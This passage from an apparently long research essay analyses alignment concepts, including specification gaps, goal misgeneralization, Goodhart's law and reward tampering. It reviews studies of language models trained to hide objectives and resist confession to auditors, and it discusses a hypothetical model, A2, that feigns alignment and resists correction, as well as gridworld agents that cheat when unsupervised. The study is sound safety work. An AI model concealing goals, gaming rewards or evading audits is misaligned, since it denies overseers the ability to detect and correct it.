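The boat race can illustrate a different kind of luck. Suppose the designers reward points, as OpenAI did, but train the boat on courses without a lagoon, where the quickest way to the finish also collects the most points. The boat learns to finish quickly. The designers then put it on a course with a lagoon, where circling earns 20 percent more points than racing.

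| Behaviour on the new course | Ideal: finish the race | Design: points | Learned: finish the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the finish | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The boat races to the finish. Its revealed specification matches the ideal specification but differs from the design specification, since it passes up 20 points it could have earned by circling. Unlike an agent too weak to exploit the loophole, this boat is able to circle. Its learned objective differs from the base objective, so it is misaligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the scoring function, so read literally, their definition implies that the boat's goal has misgeneralized, even though the boat behaves as its designers wanted.

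More varied training, the obvious remedy for a wrongly learned goal, would do harm here. If the designers added courses with lagoons and kept the same reward, the boat would learn to circle. Its revealed specification would then match the design specification but no longer match the ideal specification.

There is no reason to expect such errors to cancel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalize badly from it. In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the post's author sees no reason why inner and outer alignment problems should be mutually exclusive.

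So a wrong learned objective implies a design-revealed gap only if the system is competent and the situations considered include those where the objectives disagree. A gap doesn't imply a wrong objective, either. The door-seeking agent with a bad map has a gap and the right objective, and an agent that never learned to steer has a gap and perhaps no objective. A gap also doesn't imply that the designers would object to the behaviour, as the fortunate boat shows. If a competent system had no gap in any possible situation, its learned objective would recommend the same actions as the design specification everywhere, but nobody can check every situation.

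### Auditing a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) tested how much auditors can find out in practice. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, whether or not the user benefited. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained a model to pursue this objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write numbers with needless decimal places. They then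 fine-tuned it on example answers and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide the objective. They held some of the biases back from this later training, so a model that exploited those as well would have learned something more general than a list of habits.

One of the biases gave the model a motive for secrecy similar to A2's. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training flaws may have affected the model's behaviour. A model that aims for high scores should therefore not admit that aim.

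Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the team that failed was the one without access to the training data. This is weak evidence about the value of the data, because only one team lacked it and teams differ in skill. But it fits the results of Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which gave the same game to AI agents in July 2025. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals won 13 percent of the time, or 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and inspecting the internals were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have raised the scores.

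The model's odd behaviour, including needless decimal places and film recommendations, was visible in its ordinary answers, but the auditors did not know the single objective that explained it all. The audit is also a slightly awkward test of the argument for inclusion, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded this behaviour. There may have been no gap relative to the reward they used. A gap appears only if we take the design specification to be that of an ordinary helpful assistant. The audit tests whether people can discover an existing objective, and does not measure how often training on a correct reward produces a wrong one.

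Asking the model worked poorly. Marks and colleagues had some success with prompts that bypass the assistant's usual role. The model revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples when made to write the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when made to continue a third-person description of the assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues replicated the work on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and added further training against confession, after which both rates fell to almost zero. Confessions under direct questioning became equally rare, even when the AI system questioning the model already knew the secret.

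They then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, wrote a needless decimal or urged someone to vote, and when it read the documents about the biases. The behaviour alone did not make this kind of common cause obvious. But the researchers did not test this in an audit, and do not know whether a team unaware of the answer would have understood what the feature meant.

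### Later audits

Auditors do much better when a system doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. A2 would, by construction, be harder to catch.

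*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of concealed behaviours. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary chat, the investigator included the right answer among its guesses 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, and did not inspect the target's internals. Tools that did inspect the internals helped with some models and made the investigator worse with others. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51.3 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training not to confess, but 22.2 percent for models that had learned from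 demonstrations and had the stronger training.

One of the 14 behaviours illustrates the problem of unobserved situations. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator that never claims to work there sees no gap, however long the conversation, and the investigator using ordinary chat rarely found the behaviour. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. Making the model write messages from imaginary users did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim itself and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

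These success rates may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate, narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make a model easier to audit. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools for explaining language models, it is unclear whether the tools' benefits on implanted behaviours transfer to natural ones.

To measure what access to a model's internals adds, researchers have to hold the observed behaviour fixed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small language models, each trained to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on how closely it is supervised. An AI auditor sees ten inputs with the model's answers and has to predict its answers to other inputs. Some models explain their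 rule truthfully when asked, some were not trained to explain themselves, and some confidently cite a false rule.

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for one worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internals. When they were absent or false, tools that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. These gains are modest given how simple the rules were, since some depended on a single item of the input.

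Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let $D$ be the record of inputs and answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $G$ be the accuracy that the best possible predictor gains when it receives $W$ as well as $D$, $V$ and $X$. Then

$$G \le \sqrt{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)/2}$$

The quantity $I$ on the right is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces the auditor's uncertainty about the new answer, given the record, the explanation and the new input. If the observed behaviour already determines how the model will answer, looking inside adds nothing. A1 and A2 have the same training record, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which of them will behave well unwatched. Only $V$ or $W$ could help the auditor distinguish them, and A2 has a reason to make $V$ misleading.

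## Other causes of the gap, and the border with robustness

Many systems behave in ways their reward function doesn't favor without having learned a wrong goal, or any goal. In their reward-modeling paper, Leike and colleagues list several reasons for the reward-result gap, and most of them are ways training can go badly even though the reward function is right.

### How training fails under a good reward

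The reward may come too rarely. Suppose an agent has to choose correctly at 20 forks in a row before it receives any reward. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million episodes, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

The reward may also have the wrong order of magnitude. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the adjustments that many learning algorithms make, which can ruin training. Leike and colleagues had to rescale rewards to between −1 and 1 for A2C, one of the two algorithms in their gridworld experiments.

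Poor reward shaping is a related cause. Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards the main one, such as a reward for getting closer to a door. Even if these additions leave the best policy unchanged, an agent may settle in a dead end next to the door, because getting out means first moving away from the door.

Badly chosen settings can also stall training. A2C was unstable in the gridworlds and sometimes stopped varying its actions too early. Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times per gridworld and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

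Even an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can explore too little. Exploration can also make a bad policy work for a while. In one gridworld, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. The Rainbow algorithm learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move carried it towards a box. This made its choice hard to predict and worked reasonably well, but training gradually cut the share of random moves to 1 percent, after which the agent mostly bumped into the wall.

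The remaining causes on the list are unintended behaviour during learning, changes in the environment, and inputs that an adversary crafts to mislead the agent. In the gridworld Island Navigation, where the agent should cross an island without touching the water, both algorithms learned a good route but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning it.

None of these causes requires the agent to have learned an objective. Most of them lead to the incompetent behaviour that Shah and colleagues exclude from goal misgeneralization, but a change in the environment may expose either a wrong goal or an agent that cannot cope.

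Leike and colleagues also suggest that designers may have to fit the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering the agent away from unsafe states, instead of using the reward only to express what they want. If an agent often slips, the designers might penalize every cell next to the lava, even though they don't object to the agent being there. This remedy is awkward because it moves the design specification away from the ideal specification in order to bring the revealed specification closer to the ideal.

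### Five levels instead of three

In 2019, DeepMind researchers added two levels to the 2018 scheme, which turned its two gaps into four. The model specification, between the ideal and design specifications, is the best proxy that a chosen formalism allows, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification, between the design and revealed specifications, is the agent and environment code that actually runs.

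The researchers wanted to connect specification problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, and the researchers matched three of them to gaps in the chain.

| Gap | Example | Form of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
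| Ideal to model | The robot's state does not record whether a mug is cracked | Regressional |
| Model to design | The boat circles for points | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent rewrites its reward function | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent explores unsafely | No direct match |

The ideal-model gap exists because every formalism leaves something out. If a robot's state records where a mug is but not whether it is cracked, no reward function over those states can tell a cracked mug from a whole one. Regressional Goodhart is the corresponding statistical effect: selecting for a high measurement also selects for error in the measurement. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ is the true goal $G$ plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$, then

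$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,m$$

When the true value and the measurement error have equal variances, an option measured at 4 has an expected true value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact measure.

The model-design gap includes flawed proxies. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into unusual situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. On the boat's course, following the track scores well compared with similar routes, but going to the lagoon scores even better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime, which they compare to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. The other kind of extremal Goodhart comes from a proxy that is too simple. In one gridworld, the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal quickly, and the quickest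 route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The reward doesn't depend on the box, so the agent has no reason to take the slightly longer route that would leave the box movable.

### Tampering

The design-implementation gap includes reward tampering. In the Rocks and Diamonds gridworld, the designers want diamonds in a goal area and reward the agent for each one it delivers. But the agent can change the reward function so that rocks count too. Because there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent can earn more reward this way without delivering more diamonds. The corresponding form of Goodhart's law is causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes on the measure without affecting the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

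Leike and colleagues list four things an agent might tamper with: the user's feedback, the observations the reward model uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward. They distinguish tampering from reward gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward function without altering how it works. A more accurate reward model can in principle prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

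They put both under "reward hacking" and do not list tampering among the causes of the reward-result gap. But successful tampering would probably create such a gap by their definition, because an observer watching an agent overwrite the register would infer an objective like "keep this number high", which is not the reward function the designers wrote.

Gaming and tampering are hard to separate when the reward depends on what the agent sees. In another gridworld, an agent's task is to water tomatoes, and its reward is the number that look watered. If it walks onto a cell with a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered. The classification depends on how one describes the designers' plan. If the design specification is "tomatoes that are watered", the agent has tampered with its observations, but if it is "tomatoes that look watered", the agent has found a loophole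 in a bad reward. Leike and colleagues classed this behavior as a form of reward gaming, but under the 2019 chain, interference with observations is tampering.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent exploits the proxy to pursue a different goal. Such an agent could use any difference between what the designers want and what their code rewards, so the researchers concluded that adversarial Goodhart could arise anywhere in the chain between the ideal and implementation specifications. They were also unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, since a badly chosen formalism can fail in systematic ways too.

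### Where learned optimizers fit

Hubinger compared the scheme with the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Although the two seemed to match in the way Shah and colleagues later adopted, Hubinger preferred to call inner alignment a subproblem of closing the design-revealed gap, because it concerns only mesa-optimizers.

One of the researchers behind the 2019 chain agreed about inner alignment but had doubts about outer alignment. Tampering falls between the design and revealed specifications, yet it looks like an outer alignment problem because it comes from flaws in how the designers implemented the base objective, not from the objective the system learned.

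If that is right, the common practice of equating the design-revealed gap with inner misalignment is mistaken, because the gap also contains failures that involve no learned objective, such as a stalled training run, and tampering, which is an outer problem. Inner and outer alignment are easier to map onto the five levels. Outer alignment would cover everything from the ideal to the implementation specification, and inner alignment would be one of several problems in the final gap.

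The researchers' updated text also places learned optimizers in the implementation-revealed gap rather than the design-implementation gap, because training can produce them even if the implementation specification matches the ideal specification. They added that one can see this as a robustness problem.

They also noted that the problem looks different from one level down. A mesa-optimizer's objective is itself a kind of proxy for the base objective, and all four forms of Goodhart's law can reappear between the two:

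- Regressional: the mesa-objective is an inaccurate copy of the base objective.
- Extremal: pursuing the mesa-objective happens to produce what the base objective rewards, as a side effect.
- Causal: the system does well on the base objective only as a means to its own end.
- Adversarial: the system deliberately appears aligned, as A2 does.

From the designers' point of view, then, a wrong mesa-objective may be a robustness failure under a good specification. But it also serves as the mesa-optimizer's specification, and it is a bad one relative to the base objective. A wrong learned objective could therefore be a specification problem in another sense, although nobody wrote that specification.

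In a later overview, one of the same researchers went back to three levels and put both robustness problems and inner alignment problems in the design-revealed gap. The researcher predicted that robustness problems would matter less in advanced systems, while inner alignment problems would remain. If so, wrong goals would make up more of the gap, and equating it with inner misalignment would become less inaccurate.

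### Applying the gridworlds rule to a wrong goal

Under the 2017 gridworlds rule, a problem is a specification problem if the observed reward $R$ differs from the hidden performance function $R^*$, and a robustness problem otherwise. In terms of the five levels, $R$ is what the implementation delivers. Flawed formalisms, flawed proxies and tampering all make $R$ differ from $R^*$. If the two are identical, any remaining failure must arise between the implementation and the agent's behaviour.

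The design-revealed gap therefore falls partly under specification and partly under robustness. Tampering is a specification problem, while learning a wrong goal from a correct reward is a robustness problem, as are exploring too little and running into the lava.

This placement fits poorly with one of Leike and colleagues' arguments. They point out that any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, since a more robust agent would probably collect more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They suggest that specification problems may therefore deserve higher priority.

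The argument works for an agent that is trying to get reward and failing, but not for the maze agent if its goal is to reach red things, because becoming a door-seeker would not get it to any more of them. Further training in mazes with blue doors could correct it, but the correction would come from the training process, not from the agent's own efforts. A2 even has a reason to resist correction. A wrong learned goal therefore shares the property that led Leike and colleagues to put specification problems first, although their rule classifies it as a robustness problem.

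### Goal misgeneralization in two places

Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralization in the design-revealed gap, but they also call it a form of robustness failure and a strict subset of the cases in which a model generalizes badly.

These two placements are compatible because the design-revealed gap is defined by which two objectives differ, while robustness, as Shah and colleagues use the word, concerns failures that appear in situations unlike those in training. The maze agent that walks past a blue door fits both descriptions. The paper's subtitle, *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, is also consistent with this, since the correct specification is the design specification.

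A conflict arises only if every problem must belong to one category, as the gridworlds rule requires.

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the problem under robustness but distinguish two kinds of failure. They classify cases like the maze agent's as objective robustness failures, and argue that these carry different risks from ordinary robustness failures, in which the agent fails to do anything useful.

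*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a forum post, distinguishes objective robustness from capability robustness and treats inner alignment as a subproblem of objective robustness. According to the post, inner alignment guarantees objective robustness, but objective robustness does not require inner alignment, because a system might pursue the right objective in new situations without being a mesa-optimizer. The guarantee presumably needs qualifying when one infers the objective from behaviour. The door-seeking agent with the faulty map has the right learned objective, but an observer would say that it seeks red things.

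The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the border by sorting misalignment according to its cause. Goal misspecification means the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Goal misgeneralisation means a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. This division accounts for the maze agent's failure, but it leaves out agents that never learned to do anything coherent.

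### The gridworlds with language models

Two papers from 2026 reran the gridworlds with language models as the agents, and both compared $R$ with $R^*$. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of the gridworlds without changing the models' weights. Each model played three episodes, wrote itself a short list of rules based on the results, and repeated this twice. In one version, the model saw only its reward. In the other, it also got a one-bit warning after every dangerous step, with no explanation.

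Gallego defined the functions slightly differently from the 2017 paper, so two gridworlds switched between the specification and robustness categories. In Off Switch, the agent can cross a tile that shuts it down half the time, or take a longer route past a button that disables the shutdown. In the 2017 paper, the hidden performance function $R^*$ counted only the episodes without a shutdown, so it differed from $R$. In Gallego's version, the two are always equal. In Whisky and Gold, drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random. The two functions were equal in the 2017 paper, but Gallego subtracted the 5 points from $R^*$, so the two differ.

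The table shows Claude's median hidden score in the last round over three runs, and the category that the 2017 rule assigns under each set of definitions.

| Gridworld | Under 2017 definitions | Under Gallego's definitions | Reward only | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects (the box) | Specification | Specification | 35 | 43 |
| Off Switch | Specification | Robustness | 38 | 42 |
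| Absent Supervisor | Specification | Specification | 17 | 25 |
| Boat Race | Specification | Specification | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold | Robustness | Specification | 44 | 44 |

The results fit the 2017 categories better than the new ones. Warnings helped in all four of the original specification problems. They made no difference in Whisky and Gold, because drinking the whisky also ruins the visible score, so the model could learn to avoid it from reward alone. We would expect this pattern if agents have an incentive to solve robustness problems but not specification problems. The evidence is limited, with only three runs each, and Gemini's results were less clear. In Absent Supervisor, for example, Gemini's median score was 41 with or without warnings.

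Gallego describes the boat race result as reward hacking, in which reflecting on reward led Claude to abandon a safe policy. But Claude's median visible reward was also low, at −5, compared with 10 for the safe policy it used when it did not reflect. An agent that earns less of the reward it is trying to maximize is failing to optimize its reward function, rather than exploiting a flaw in it. That is a robustness failure, even though the gridworld is officially a specification problem, because the rule classifies gridworlds and not the reasons agents fail in them.

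Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, covered all nine gridworlds and kept the 2017 division between specification and robustness. They first tested four models that had not been trained for the task, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without telling them the aim. The models did well in three of the four robustness gridworlds but poorly in the lava world. In several specification gridworlds, their observed reward exceeded their hidden score.

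High hidden scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 in Off Switch, close to the maximum, because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an item to collect and moved onto it. It then interpreted the shutdown as having picked up the item.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds. Before training, the models had low scores and no gap between observed and hidden reward. After training, a gap appeared in both specification problems. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over one arrow, but their hidden reward was near 0. The researchers also tried finer-grained feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves, but none of these solved the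 problems they were tried on. In the lava world, by contrast, training worked well at every model size.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and then never try the safe one. This explanation does not fit the boat race very well. The boat gains 3 points for crossing an arrow and loses 1 for each move. It can cross an arrow every second move whether it completes laps or goes back and forth, so both strategies earn 1 point per two moves. A model that explored more would discover laps, but they would earn no more reward than going back and forth.

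Absent Supervisor has a similar difficulty. The agent can reach its goal in 3 steps by crossing a forbidden tile or in 9 steps by going around it. It loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time.

| Policy | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
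| Always go around | 41 | 41 |

The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, closer to the second policy than to the first. It was apparently learning to do what the reward function rewards. Better exploration would bring it even closer to cheating whenever the supervisor was away.

Exploration better explains the gap in Island Navigation, where the reward is correct. The 1.5- to 7-billion-parameter models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models treated water as the goal, probably because an episode ends at either one. The reward of −1 per step then reinforced this behavior. Wandering for 50 steps loses 50 points, while walking into the water after 5 steps loses 5. The training algorithm compares episodes, so if none reaches the goal, one that ends quickly in the water ranks highest. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model overcame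 this problem and scored about 45, but the result was not consistent across runs.

Under the gridworlds rule, this is a robustness problem, but it is also a clear gap between the design and revealed specifications. The behaviour is coherent enough to describe as pursuing a goal, "reach the water". But it is not goal misgeneralization, because the behaviour already scores badly in training. It may not involve a wrong goal either, if the models were trying to reach the right cell and did not recognize it.

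## Experiments in which the reward was correct and the goal was not

To show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, researchers need an agent that does well throughout training and then competently does something else in a new setting. The models in Island Navigation did not do this. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations with agents that did, and Shah and colleagues added more in 2022.

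### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this as its example of a wrongly learned goal.

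An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin a little less often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

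Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. Neither team changed the reward function to get these improvements, which is good evidence that the reward was not at fault.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

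In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of the cases where the red line didn't block the way to it (n = 102). This is a weaker example than CoinRun because the reward was for reaching a yellow line and the test mazes had none. The reward function therefore doesn't determine which object is right, and the agent has the wrong goal only if its designers cared about shape.

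The keys-and-chests game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its inventory. It still opened chests, so whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on how low its reward must be to qualify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition does not specify this threshold.

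### The anti-expert and the monster gridworld

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the reward it has just received. In training, a partner bot that knows the order sometimes accompanies it, so the agent learns to follow the bot and remember the route.

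The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, repeatedly lost reward, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent could still navigate. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure.

The agent's reward never depended on following the bot, but the agent was also trained to predict where the bot was. If the design specification is everything the designers optimized, it included this prediction task, which made the bot especially salient to the agent.

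The monster gridworld contains apples, shields and monsters. An apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster −1, but if the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields are useful only while there are monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and it picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

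The agent received rewards for apples but never for shields, so its training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But valuing shields too highly reduced its reward only slightly over 25 steps. In the test, its behaviour was somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields.

| Experiment | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification in the test | Measured inside the system |
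|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | 10 for the coin | Move right | The critic's estimates |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Reward for the cheese | Reach the top right corner | Nothing |
| Maze with line | Reach the line (if shape matters) | Reward for the yellow line | Reach the yellow object | Nothing |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Reward for each chest | Collect keys, open some chests | Nothing |
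| Anti-expert | Visit spheres in the right order | Plus for right spheres, minus for wrong ones | Follow the partner | Nothing |
| Monster gridworld | Collect apples, avoid monsters | +1 per apple, −1 per collision | Collect apples and too many shields | Nothing |

### The actor and the critic

Only the CoinRun experiment examined more than the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with an actor-critic method, which produces a policy, called the actor, and a critic that estimates how much reward the agent will go on to earn from a given situation.

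During training, the critic's estimates help to judge the actor's moves. In the simplest version, a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ that earns reward $r$ gets the score

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Training makes a move more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. After training, the critic has no further role and the actor chooses moves without it. In these agents, both read from the same image-processing network, so one might expect them to have picked up the same goal.

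The researchers compared the critic's numerical estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimates most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the map alone can't rule out that the coin had a small effect.

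An actor with the same goal as this critic would run to the wall and stay there. In an ordinary level, an actor whose goal is to go right would do the same, because the wall stops it. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

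Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, stepping through the wall has a score of

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3$$

The actor takes the step every time, even though it is a clear mistake by the critic's estimates. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the critic learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

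The revealed specification of this agent is "move right". This describes the agent's behavior accurately but omits the wall that the critic values. Better inference would not help, because an observer infers the specification from the agent's actions, and the critic takes no part in choosing them. If someone deleted the critic after training, or swapped it for one that values coins, the agent would play exactly as before, so even perfect inverse reinforcement learning would produce the same result for all three versions.

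The difference would matter if training resumed with the coins scattered. A critic that already assigned high value to coins would give good scores to moves towards a coin from the start. A critic that assigned high value to the wall would give bad scores to any move away from the wall, even towards a coin, until the agent had collected enough coins to correct the critic. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues note that an actor might learn a wrong goal even when its critic has learned the true values. Someone who inspected only the critic of such an agent would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the right goal.

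Giving the agent two revealed specifications, one for each part, conflicts with the idea that a revealed specification should describe what the system does. The critic doesn't act in the game, and inferring an objective from its estimates requires access to the system's internals.

It is also unclear which part of the agent holds the learned objective, if that means an objective the agent represents and uses to choose its actions. The critic represents something like an objective, but the trained agent does not use the critic to choose actions. The actor chooses them, and the experiment did not establish whether the actor represents "further right" as a goal or has only learned skills for getting there.

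The permeable wall is an odd test, since there was never anything beyond the wall in training and both parts had to extrapolate. The experiment also covers only one game and one learning algorithm. Still, it shows that two parts of a system can have different proxies, which a definition that judges only the whole agent will miss. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), for instance, proposes a causal test of intention, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its behaviour. The original CoinRun agent would still go to the end of the level if the coin were guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with scattered coins would change its behaviour and therefore did intend to get it. This distinction is useful, but the test does not assess the critic.

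### Looking for a goal inside the network

Neither of the two original papers demonstrates a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not depend on it. An agent that runs to the right might be searching for routes, or it might be using a large set of learned reactions.

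Shah and colleagues describe one toy system with an explicit learned objective. An assistant watches Alice book flights and looks for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her choices. It then books the flight that scores highest under those weights. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In the training examples, she keeps choosing non-stop night flights over flights with a stop, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well.

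Suppose the assistant has learned the second set and must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. The day flight scores −3 and the night flight −12 by Alice's weights, but they score 3 and 11 by the assistant's, so it books the night flight. The wrong objective is inside the system, but the assistant isn't a learned optimizer, because the designers built the search for the best flight and only the weights are learned.

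In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the behaviour and internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The network did not always go to the corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, and a prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4 percent of the time. The same policy seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, much like the imaginary network that goes to red objects in small mazes and to doors in large ones.

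They then found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, whose activity tracks the position of the cheese. To check that the network uses them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values to a high number often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, with no retraining. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better, so other parts of the network presumably track it too.

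This agent may go to the corner even when the network can find the cheese. The cheese channels are close to a learned objective in the loose sense, but they are not evidence of search.

### Why training settles on one goal

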